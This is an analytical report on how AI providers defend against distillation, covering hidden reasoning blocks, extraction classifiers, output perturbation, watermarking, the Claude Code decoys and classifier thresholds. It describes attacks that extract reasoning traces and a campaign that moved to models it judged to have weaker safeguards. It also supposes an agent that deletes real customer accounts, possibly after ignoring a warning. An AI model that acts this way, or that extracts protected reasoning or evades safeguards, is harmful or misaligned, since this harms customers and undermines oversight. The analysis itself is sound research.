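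Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all API users. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards all the reasoning after that message. An error alerts the developer to the problem, but a developer who doesn't know about OpenAI's rule might only see that the agent has become slower or worse.

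Both companies also limit which models can read a block. An older model with weaker safeguards might reveal reasoning that a newer one would protect, so OpenAI stops older model families from reading newer models' reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, lists which Claude models can read one another's blocks. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's. Blocks from four recent models, including Fable 5.2, also work only in the account that created them or in a linked one, such as another account in the same organisation. This makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue its collected conversations in new accounts.

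### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic's estimate of a 90 to 99% cut in the data that distillers collect rests on early evidence and covers only reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower. A distiller who collects Claude's ordinary answers, or the summaries, may be getting as much as before.

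日本時事新聞 adds that the reduction applies to reasoning extracted on Anthropic's own platform. Distillers have also used Claude through cloud companies, and some may have moved there or to another company's models. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected method would make the defences look more effective than they are. The range is also wide. If distillers used to collect a billion reasoning tokens a week, they would still get 10 million after a 99% cut and 100 million after a 90% cut.

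OpenAI tested how often six attacking models could extract reasoning, rather than counting what distillers took. The attackers adapted to the replies they received and had only the information available to an outside user. Their average success rate at extracting reasoning about earlier questions fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, with its September launch safeguards, to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

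The improvement is large, but both the model and its safeguards changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much any one defence contributed. The check on edited conversations probably helped most in protecting earlier reasoning. It can do less to protect reasoning about the current question, because a user can ask for that without editing an old conversation.

A distiller can also try thousands of times, so even a 0.2% success rate could yield some traces. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, users made 16,000 attempts over two days in July. If attempts like these succeeded 54% of the time, they would yield 8,640 traces. At 0.2% they would yield 32, which would be of little use for training. However, a low average can include one technique that works every time, and a distiller who found it would use it for all 16,000 attempts.

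Neither figure measures the effect on honest users. Anthropic did publish a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for its extraction classifier. OpenAI's document doesn't include a rate of wrongly blocked requests, as 日本時事新聞 points out, so a system that blocked many ordinary requests for explanations could have produced the same 0.2%.

### Rewriting prompts and software

In February, while still developing these safeguards, Anthropic said it wanted them to work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". By October it acknowledged two drawbacks. Some developers had to change their software, and customers were paying for blocked requests.

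The easiest change is to reword a prompt that sets off the extraction classifier, which usually takes a few minutes once the developer knows the cause.

Changes to an agent's memory take more work. An agent resends the whole conversation with every request, so developers often have their software replace old messages with a short summary, which is called compaction. They may also cut long tool results, insert reminders, or add and remove tools as the task goes on. Each of these changes edits the conversation, which can set off the new checks. Anthropic thinks compaction on the customer's side is probably the most common reason software needs changing.

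Anthropic and OpenAI both offer compaction features that keep the reasoning usable, and Anthropic also lets developers change tools partway through. These will be enough for many developers. But a company that has spent months tuning its own compaction, perhaps so that it never drops a patient's allergies from the record, now has to trust the provider's version or rebuild its own around the new rule. Anthropic's replacement features are still in beta, and they tie the software more closely to one provider, which is awkward for a product that switches between models.

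OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, lists the new check among five changes that matter to developers moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. It says enforcement depends on which provider supplies the model. So the same code might work with one provider and fail with another.

These checks can also malfunction. On 23 January 2026, months before preserved thinking, customers who moved conversations between Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude got errors about invalid signatures on thinking blocks. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records that the company fixed the fault for new requests within hours. Conversations saved during the fault could still fail later because they contained affected blocks.

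OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect the day it published its defences, also require honest businesses to get its review and approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Companies that only build the models into their own apps don't need approval. The policies forbid anyone to extract protected reasoning, even if they don't train a model themselves, with no obvious exception for red teams testing whether the protection works.

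### Paying for the same reasoning twice

When the API removes a thinking block, the model has to continue without it. Suppose an agent has taken 60 steps and written 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each. The developer's software then replaces the first 20 steps with a summary. The 40,000 tokens of reasoning from the other 40 steps no longer match the conversation that produced them, so the API drops them. If the model has to work out a quarter of that reasoning again, the customer pays for another 10,000 tokens and waits while the model writes them. A company running 100 such agents, each summarizing its history this way ten times a day, would pay for 10 million extra tokens a day.

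The real cost could be lower if the model needs very little of its old reasoning, or higher if it repeats a long investigation. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can "significantly increase output tokens" and advises developers to use the option only until they have updated their software. 日本時事新聞 reports a similar warning from OpenAI, which says answers may also get worse.

Customers recover some of the money because Anthropic charges for the blocks it keeps as part of the input, but not for those it drops. Requests are also cheaper and faster when software only adds to a conversation, because Anthropic can reuse its stored processing of the earlier text. A developer who can adopt this design may pay less than before, but those who have a good reason to edit the conversation remain at a disadvantage.

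The loss is harder to avoid when a harm classifier causes it. If the biology classifier stops Fable 5.1 and a fallback model takes over, the fallback can't read any of Fable 5.1's reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, this is true of every fallback model it permits. A biologist whose harmless request sets off the classifier at step 50 therefore gets a weaker model that can see the messages and tool results from the first 49 steps but not the reasoning behind them. The anti-distillation measure thus makes the harm classifier's mistake more disruptive for the user. Fable 5.1 can still read its old reasoning blocks if the conversation returns to it and the customer has kept them.

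Moving work between organisations has a similar effect. If a consultant hands a half-finished session to a client with a separate account, the model continues without its earlier reasoning. The API returns no error, and the only signs may be that the next answer is slower and uses more tokens.

### When an agent goes wrong

Hiding a model's reasoning leaves customers with less to read when something fails, and this harm is the hardest to put a price on. Andrew O'Shei (2026), who works on AI and robotics, argues in the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an agent is doing in a complicated task. He concedes that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. With less of the trace visible, a bad process may run longer before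 anyone notices.

He gives no cases or measurements, but suppose a company tells an agent to delete test accounts from a database, and it deletes 300 real customers' accounts. The log of tool calls shows which accounts the agent deleted and when, but not whether it misread a column name or saw a warning and decided to carry on. In the first case the company should rename the column, and in the second it should stop giving the agent permission to delete anything. The full reasoning trace might show which happened.

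A summary might also show that the agent ignored a warning, since summaries keep the key ideas and that decision should count as one. Fable 5.1 can also send progress summaries during a long task, so that a person can step in before it ends. But the model that writes the summary may leave out a remark that looked minor until the accounts disappeared. The trace-versus-summary experiments don't help here, because they measured what a student model learns, not what a human investigator would miss. A distiller wants thousands of complete chains of steps, while an investigator mostly wants to see where the agent made a choice, so a provider could in principle write summaries that are useful to the investigator but not very useful to the distiller. Nobody seems to have tested how often current summaries omit a decision like ignoring a warning.

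The providers can still read the full trace, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for hiding it. They can check it for deception or dangerous plans without training the model to write its reasoning for an audience. This monitoring protects the public better than it protects the company in the example. A provider that monitors for misuse has no particular reason to know which of a customer's accounts are real, and an agent that deletes the wrong accounts while trying to help may not look suspicious.

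Outsiders' access to the trace now depends largely on the provider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect bad behaviour from what the model writes. It includes an external evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, of a kind that most customers couldn't carry out. But a university researcher who doubts the results can't repeat the work on GPT-6 Astra with summaries alone. The researcher could study an open-weight model, whose developer can't hide the trace from people who run it themselves, but the findings may not apply to OpenAI's model.

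### Secrets in the hidden text

Hiding the trace also protects some honest users. An agent that reads a company's files may repeat a password or a patient's name in its reasoning, and more people would see it if the full trace appeared on screen or in a support ticket. A summary can omit such details. The trace may also contain dangerous information that the model left out of its answer. OpenAI cites this as a reason to hide traces, and it applies even if nobody is training a rival model.

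However, encryption causes its own privacy problem, because developers can't see what is in the blocks they store. Many share logs of their agents' work publicly, for example to report a bug. Researchers recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, from 315,320 hidden blocks in public logs (paper abstract in Schneier, 2026, *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*). At most one block in about 570 contained such secrets, but a single working password can cause serious damage. If developers had been able to read the reasoning, at least some would presumably have noticed the secrets and deleted them before sharing the logs.

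Anthropic reduces this danger by letting only the original account use a block, so a stranger who finds a shared log can no longer have Claude read the blocks in it, though this rule doesn't cover all models. Anthropic also tells developers who remove a secret from a conversation to delete every thinking block after the point where the secret first appeared, because they can't check which blocks repeat it. If a password turns up at step 3 of a 60-step task, a careful developer has to delete nearly all of the agent's reasoning.

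## Can altered or watermarked outputs stop copying without harming honest users?

A distiller who can't get the hidden reasoning can still train on the answers, so a provider could alter the answers it sends out. Output perturbation makes a student model learn less from them, while a watermark lets the provider later recognise a model trained on them. Most of the evidence on both comes from experiments with small open models, not commercial services.

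### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes by drawing each token at random, with probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tilt these probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student. The chance of drawing the token x becomes

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp( log p(x) / τ + λ × Δ(x) ),

where

Δ(x) = [ log q′(x) − log q(x) ] / ε.

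| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p(x) | The teacher's usual probability for x |
| τ | Temperature; a higher value makes unlikely tokens more common |
| q(x) | The probability that a proxy gives x; the proxy is a small model that stands in for the unknown student |
| q′(x) | The same probability after a small change to the proxy's weights that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as maths |
| ε | The size of that change |
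| Δ(x) | An estimate of how much training on x would harm the proxy |
| λ | The strength of the defence; at zero, the teacher writes normally |
| Z | The number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1 |

Δ is positive for tokens to which the worsened proxy gives a higher probability than the original did. Savani and colleagues show that, for small changes, training on these tokens would push the proxy's weights in the harmful direction. The provider therefore needs only two runs of the proxy per token, which takes far less computing than a trial training step for every word in the vocabulary.

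Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the teacher would normally write "so" with probability 60%, "then" with 30% and "thus" with 10%. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so", +0.5 for "then" and zero for "thus", the probabilities become 38%, 52% and 10%. Any of the three words would still make sense, but a reasoning trace contains hundreds of such choices.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on maths problems, with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the defence didn't depend on guessing the student correctly. They compared the method with raising the temperature until the teacher's text became poor training data. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its accuracy before distillation cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the student also fell below that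 level, while the teacher still got 70% right.

That is a much better trade-off, but a fall to 70% accuracy is still a large loss. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a replication at ETH Zurich, treats 70% as the lowest usable accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and describes it as a drop of 20 points. The teacher would therefore get about three answers in ten wrong instead of one. In return, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%.

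Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. One of the published traces, from a teacher with 70.8% accuracy, repeats the word "fiber" several times before it solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also test whether the text remains fluent and usable. This matters more now than in 2025 because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly show summaries of their models' reasoning, while Savani and colleagues designed the method for models that show it in full. To protect what remains visible, the companies would have to alter the summaries or the answers, which customers read.

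*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) changes only a few influential parts of the trace, so that it stays coherent and a distiller is less likely to notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished it. The rewritten traces left the student with about 10% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, which is close to random guessing. Swapping only 30 tokens had little effect.

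### Cheaper defences in DistillGuard

A provider could also edit finished answers without any proxy model. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine ways of doing so: three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two length limits, and removal of the working. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student, a smaller Qwen model, trained on its answers to 10,000 prompts. Jiang scored each defence with two ratios:

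distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it).

A good defence would make both numbers low. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of defence and how much it lowers the teacher's score, as a percentage of the teacher's normal score.

| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Cost to users, maths | Cost to users, coding |
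|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 23.5% | 1.2% |
| No working shown | 31.4% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 7.4% |
| Cut after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13.0% | 0% |

Removing the working was the only change that had much effect on the student model, and only in maths. Small differences in the table mean little, since the coding test has 164 problems and the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% is only four problems. Paraphrasing perhaps has the worst trade-off between protection and harm to honest users, because it broke some of the teacher's code and did nothing to prevent copying.

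Removing the working cut the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is odd, because in Jiang's design the defence deletes the derivation only after the teacher has finished its answer, so the final answer should survive. Some of the drop may come from how the experiment stripped or graded the answers, and it might be smaller in a real service. The student's drop is easier to believe, because a student can't learn steps that are missing from its training data.

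Deliberately wrong answers are the most worrying option for honest users. Jiang had the teacher write plausible solutions that reached the wrong result, and replaced a random share of the good answers with them, one in 20 at the mildest setting. A distiller can check maths answers or run code and throw away the failures, but someone who asks how much of a medicine is safe for a child usually can't check the answer. Jiang didn't test medical questions or any other safety-relevant advice.

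The study used one teacher and one student from the same model family, and a distiller who asked each question once and kept every answer. Jiang notes that the defences might harm a student from another family more, but would harm a cleverer distiller less.

### How capable is the distiller?

Libon and colleagues centrally argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without stating what the distiller can do. They propose specifying the distiller's data budget (the number of different prompts it has), its query budget (the number of requests it can make), and the service's interface profile (what the service lets customers control and see).

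They then changed these assumptions one at a time for antidistillation sampling, keeping the original models and a data budget of 5,231 prompts. The original test assumed one request per prompt and no editing of the collected text. When they applied simple cleaning to that text, the student rose above its undistilled accuracy at every setting that left the teacher usable. With two requests per prompt, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest of the five settings.

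Libon and colleagues have a good argument for allowing those extra requests. If the defence makes the teacher wrong more often, honest customers will have to ask again too. At 70% accuracy, a customer needs at least 1.4 attempts on average to get a right answer, so the distiller should be allowed the same number. A stronger defence therefore justifies a larger query budget, which weakens the defence. With budgets matched this way, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings too.

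Letting customers write the start of the model's response mattered almost as much. Some services offer this feature, which developers use to keep the format consistent. With it and a larger query budget, the defence lost nearly all its effect across the usable range. Anthropic removed the feature from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, while DeepSeek still offers it. Libon and colleagues take the removal as a sign that providers see the interface as a security matter, though they cite no statement that Anthropic did it to stop distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found more generally that such defences are weak once students also use reinforcement learning, unless the provider damages the teacher's text very badly (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

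### A defence that changes nothing for a single account

Diao and colleagues propose Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, a method that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged and alters only the random numbers used to draw tokens. Normally each account gets its own random numbers, but under this method accounts that ask similar questions share them.

The software sorts each question into a group by meaning, then computes the random numbers used to generate the answer from the group and the number of questions the account has already asked in it. A single account gets new random numbers each time, so its answers keep their original distribution and remain independent of one another. But if a distiller asks the same question from 50 new accounts, all 50 use the same random numbers and get the same answer.

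Few of the examples the distiller pays for are therefore different from one another. In the simplest version of the method, with K accounts that each make T requests, the bound on the student's error (the gap between its performance on the training data and on new data) shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, this makes the bound about seven times as large. Diao and colleagues report that students did worse at maths and coding in tests with a large Qwen model as the teacher.

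The guarantee is strong for a person with one account. It also covers refusals, because a model that refuses a prompt 30% of the time will still do so for that person. The guarantee is weaker for groups. Two students who each ask the same homework question for the first time could receive identical text, and a teacher might think one copied the other.

Safety testers could also miss dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. Fifty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of revealing this. If the testers spread those attempts over 50 new accounts that share their random numbers, they effectively make one attempt, with a 2% chance. They could avoid the problem by using a single account, but only if they knew about the defence.

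### Altering answers only for suspects

Another way to spare honest users is to alter text only for accounts that a detector has flagged. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, add a steering vector to the teacher's activations when a flagged user sends a request. The vector is the average difference between the activations for answers in an unusual style and for normal answers to the same prompts. At each layer where they apply it, the new activation is

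x̃ = x + α × ‖x‖ × v,

where x is the original list of numbers, ‖x‖ its length, v the steering vector scaled to length 1, and α the strength. Scaling by ‖x‖ keeps the push in proportion as the activations grow or shrink.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay use four styles of altered output. The model thinks aloud, fills the text with jargon, digresses to an irrelevant problem, or starts with a wrong approach and then corrects itself. The software picks a style for each request so that the distiller can't learn to filter out a single pattern. Ngo and Chattopadhyay say this largely preserves correct answers and adds little computation. But if a length limit cuts off an answer in the last style, the customer may receive only the wrong approach.

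Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that a detector exists and don't study its accuracy, so their method is subject to the detector's errors. Because distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than distillers. Distillers it missed would get normal text, and a benchmark team it wrongly flagged would publish scores for a model the provider had altered.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer altering answers to banning accounts because a banned distiller opens new accounts, while one who doesn't notice the changes keeps paying for bad data. A customer wrongly flagged as a distiller would also keep paying for bad data and wouldn't know to report the mistake, as with Claude Fable 5's hidden limit.

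### How a watermark works

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from training on the text, but it can provide evidence afterwards that they did. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to randomly split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers see no pattern because the lists keep changing, but anyone with the key can recreate them and count the green tokens.

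Text from another source should contain green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens tested, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g the number of green tokens found. The top of the fraction is the surplus over the expected number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With T = 1,000, γ = 0.25 and g = 310, the expected number is 250 and z is about 4.4. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 100,000 tests.

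A watermark is much harder to detect in short text. If 31 of only 100 tokens are green, the proportion is the same but z is 1.4, which unmarked text would reach about one time in ten. Some text is also hard to mark, because a model that quotes a law or completes a line of code often has only one correct next token, whether or not it is green.

### Does the mark survive in a student?

A student model trained on watermarked text may learn a slight preference for the green tokens. Sander and colleagues, in 2024 work cited by Diao and colleagues, called watermarks "radioactive" because they left traces in models fine-tuned on marked text. Statistical tests could detect these traces even when only a small part of the training text was marked. Xu and colleagues have since designed a fingerprint specifically to detect distillation.

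A faint preference for green tokens can be enough to detect the watermark because the provider can generate as much text from the student as it needs. If 26% of the student's tokens are green instead of the expected 25%, z is about 7.3 over 100,000 tokens, provided the text isn't repetitive and unrelated models don't show the same surplus. A distiller might weaken the watermark by rewriting the training text, mixing in other data or training further, so the result for ordinary fine-tuning may not hold against a determined company.

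A positive test also can't prove unauthorised distillation by itself, because a developer may have collected outputs that customers published on the web. A student model trained on those outputs would carry the mark even if its developer had never opened an account. The provider would need other evidence, such as account records, to connect the developer with the original requests.

The same mark can also tell the public that a text came from AI, but the two uses have different requirements.

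| | Labelling AI text | Tracing copying |
|---|---|---|
| Text available | Often a few hundred words | As much as the student will write |
| Who runs the test | Teachers, editors, websites | The provider, and perhaps a court's expert |
| What the mark must survive | Editing and translation | Filtering, rewriting and further training |
| Who suffers from a false alarm | A writer accused of using AI | A developer accused of copying |

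The main conflict is over who can test for a watermark. Watermarks are useful as labels only if many people can check for them, but a distiller who can check can keep rewriting the text until the watermark disappears. A provider could run the public test on its own servers and limit how often people use it, or embed a second watermark with a private key. A second watermark further restricts the model's choice of words, so the provider would have to check again whether the answers got worse.

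### Could these methods change refusals?

A refusal often depends on the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of starting to refuse a borderline prompt and a 45% chance of starting to help. If a watermark multiplies the weight of green tokens by seven and only the helpful opening is green, the chance of helping rises to 85%. If only the refusal is green, the chance of helping falls to about 10%. For a clearly dangerous prompt that the model refuses 99.9% of the time, the chance of helping could rise from 0.1% to 0.7%.

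These shifts might not average out. In the basic scheme, the green list depends on the preceding token. The token before an answer is often a fixed marker, so every answer would then begin with the same green list. A provider could fix this by leaving the first few tokens unmarked, and could measure the effect by sending the same harmful and harmless prompts with and without the watermark.

Antidistillation sampling could change refusals in the same way, and one published trace contains a refusal. While solving a problem about a painter's income, the teacher model wrote that it was "not designed to help with painting charges or sales calculations", then solved the problem anyway. In another trace, a question about jaguars and beetles produced fragments about alcohol, cannabis and overdoses. A harm classifier that reads the output might block such an answer even though the question was harmless.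 The second trace comes from a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy to 28.4%, which no provider would use, and these single examples don't show how often either problem occurs.

Steering vectors could affect a harm check more directly, because they change the model's activations, and Anthropic's newer classifier system starts with a probe that reads those activations. The same conversation could therefore get a different harm score once a detector has flagged the user and steering is on. A provider that used both would have to retest the probe with each steering style switched on.

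The main experiments don't settle any of this, because they don't measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests or whether its advice on something like first aid stays correct. Savani and colleagues tested maths, Libon and colleagues tested GSM8K, and Jiang added coding and general conversation. Diao and colleagues tested maths, coding and image generation.

### The reports about Claude Code

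In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. The developer alex000kim (2026) read the code and found a setting for misleading copiers. When the setting is on, Claude Code signals Anthropic's servers to add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on recordings of that traffic might learn to call those tools.

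Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed a packaging error, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). It is much less clear whether the decoys ever reached a customer. They required two switches to be on, one that Anthropic sets when it builds the program and one that it controls remotely. An unsigned blog post, locoremind's *Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026), says the feature was off in the public version, but it relies on a substitute file that may not match what Anthropic shipped. Libon and colleagues describe the decoys as deployed, but they cite only alex000kim's post, which shows that the code existed but not that Anthropic used it.

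If Anthropic did switch the setting on, honest programmers would have received the decoys too, because it applied to Claude Code sessions that connected directly to Anthropic. Claude would see the false tool descriptions along with the real ones and might try to call a tool that didn't exist. There seem to be no published measurements of how often that would happen.

A separate hidden measure in Claude Code did run, but it marked requests rather than answers, according to the Chinese news report *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026). If a user's traffic went through a proxy, the program checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address was Chinese or linked to a Chinese AI lab. It recorded the results in Claude's instructions by changing the date format and punctuation in ways a person would hardly notice.

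Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed that the company started this as an experiment in March to find unauthorised resellers and possible distillation. He said that stronger measures had since replaced it and that the 1 July release would remove it. PC Format's *Anthropic potajemnie śledził część użytkowników Claude Code* (2026) also reports the confirmation and the withdrawal. The changed punctuation probably had little effect on Claude's answers. But an engineer whose laptop was set to Shanghai time and whose employer routed traffic through its own gateway would have received the same altered date as a reseller's customer. The program's release notes didn't mention the change.

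## Can the aim of stopping copying distort a harm classifier?

A harm classifier should block requests according to how dangerous they are. The aim of stopping copying distorts the classifier if it leads the provider to block more requests, or different ones, even though the danger hasn't changed. Anthropic has described one case in which its cyber safeguards hindered a distiller. That alone isn't distortion, because the safeguards may have been working as intended.

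### The Zhipu case

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, uses GTG ("Generative Threat Group") numbers to label groups the company has caught abusing its models. GTG-16006 is Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai.

Zhipu ran two campaigns. In June 2026, it rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days to collect reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and it had Claude clean them for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through the extraction software.

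The other campaign targeted cyber skills and took place before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Zhipu's researchers used public records of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a flawed program to find hidden text. They first tried to draw on Claude Fable's cyber abilities, but gave up after Anthropic's cyber safeguards "degraded" the attempts. They then used another American company's leading model to solve the challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose these models specifically because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

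A cyber classifier can hinder distillation without detecting it. A request to exploit a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal, a student or a company collecting training data. When Fable 5 blocks such a request, the user gets a refusal or an answer from a less capable model, and a model trained on either response would not learn Fable's own cyber skills.

Anthropic is the only source for why Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its account is specific about the employees' reasons, which suggests that investigators saw text in which the employees discussed them, but Anthropic published none of that text. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) similarly accused Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and of distilling a Claude Opus model. The advisory supports the claim that Zhipu distilled American models, but not the claim about Fable's safeguards.

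The safeguards also seem to have diverted Zhipu rather than stopped it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits on its own. It is unclear how much of that ability came from distillation.

If a company sees that its cyber classifier hinders a competitor's attempts to copy its model, it has a second reason, besides preventing harm, to keep the classifier strict. That could affect where it sets the threshold, which training examples it uses, how it penalizes flagged accounts or which statistics it uses to judge its safeguards.

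### A shared threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, c_FN the cost of letting misuse through (a false negative), and c_FP the cost of blocking an honest request (a false positive). Allowing the request costs p × c_FN on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. A provider that wants the lowest expected cost therefore blocks the request when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose a provider assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong flag and 99 to a miss. The threshold for flagging is then 1%. If the provider adds a commercial loss of 100 to each miss because a competitor may train on the answer, the total loss per miss rises to 199 and the threshold falls to 0.5%.

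If 10,000 requests score between 0.5% and 1%, with an average of 0.7%, about 70 are misuse and 9,930 are honest. At the original costs, blocking them all would cost 9,930 and prevent harm worth 6,930, so the provider lets them through. Once it counts the commercial loss, blocking prevents losses of 13,930 and seems worthwhile. The lower threshold does stop 70 harmful requests, but they are no more dangerous than they were when the provider judged that stopping them wasn't worth 9,930 wrong refusals.

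| What the provider counts | Cost of a wrong flag | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger only | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Danger, plus a copying loss of 100 in every miss | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Danger, plus the same loss in one miss out of 20 | 1 | 104 | 0.95% |
| Danger only, but wrong flags drive customers away | 2 | 99 | 2% |

The 0.5% figure is based on the extreme assumption that every harmful request also helps a competitor. If only one in 20 does, the threshold barely changes. Commercial pressure can also raise the threshold, because a provider that worries about losing honest customers will give more weight to wrong flags. Doubling that weight raises the threshold to about 2%, which lets more dangerous requests through.

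A provider can avoid the problem by running a separate classifier for copying. With a loss of 100 per miss, that classifier would flag requests with a probability of distillation above 1/101 (about 1%), and the harm threshold would not change. Anthropic's published design looks more like this, since Anthropic says it decides on safeguards separately for every model and policy area, depending on what the model can do.

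Anthropic's public explanations for changing its harm classifiers don't mention copying. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The schedule probably made the harm classifiers block more honest requests. Releasing a model quickly is partly a commercial aim, but a different one from stopping copying.

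Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, after government restrictions that followed a jailbreak. The classifier blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This shows that outside pressure can change a harm classifier, though here the pressure concerned cyberattacks rather than copying.

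A month later, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had just faced the largest distillation campaign it had ever measured, so the timing suggests that it was not tightening every classifier to prevent copying. However, the distillers mostly wanted coding and reasoning skills, so Anthropic could relax its biology rules without helping them much.

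The cyber classifier is a better test, but the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 "a wider safety margin" because of the model's greater cyber abilities. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Greater cyber ability makes a model both more dangerous if misused and more valuable to copy, so we would expect a strict threshold whether the aim was to prevent misuse or copying.

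Outsiders couldn't tell the motive from a published threshold alone, because some of the loss from copying may reflect a real safety risk. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, and OpenAI's cyber experiment also suggested this. If 40 of the 100 units in the example represent that danger and 60 represent lost business, safety alone would justify a threshold of 1/140, or about 0.7%. Outsiders would need to see the losses used to set the threshold, as well as the threshold itself, to know how much of the change was commercial.

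### Shared training examples

New training data can also change a classifier, even if its threshold stays the same. If Anthropic added Zhipu's requests to the cyber classifier's harmful examples, the classifier would learn more about exploits, but it might also learn to associate Zhipu's style with harm, such as its templated instructions and requests to show every step. Security exercises that a university course sends through a similar template might then get higher cyber scores than the same exercises typed by a student.

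The wording of some requests can't separate honest users from distillers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher might need for a paper and a distiller might want as training data. If 300 of 1,000 identical requests come from distillers, the most accurate score a classifier can give each request is 30%. Any threshold below that also blocks the 700 honest requests. In an extraction classifier, these would be false positives of the expected kind. But a harm classifier trained on the same examples labeled "harmful" would learn to treat ordinary mathematics as dangerous.

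Some evidence suggests that work on each kind of safeguard informs the other. Anthropic lists distillation among seven "harm areas", next to cyber operations and biological misuse, and says it used what it learned from each operation to strengthen its safeguards. It doesn't say whether it trained harm classifiers on distillers' requests. The extraction classifier and Anthropic's newer harm classifiers both work in two stages, but they could still be trained on entirely different examples.

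The evidence against shared examples is better. Anthropic says it built classifiers specifically to detect extraction. It also describes two projects in which researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The official aim was mostly to develop new medicines, but some of the work could also have produced harmful compounds. The biology classifier let most of it through "by design", because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional restrictions.

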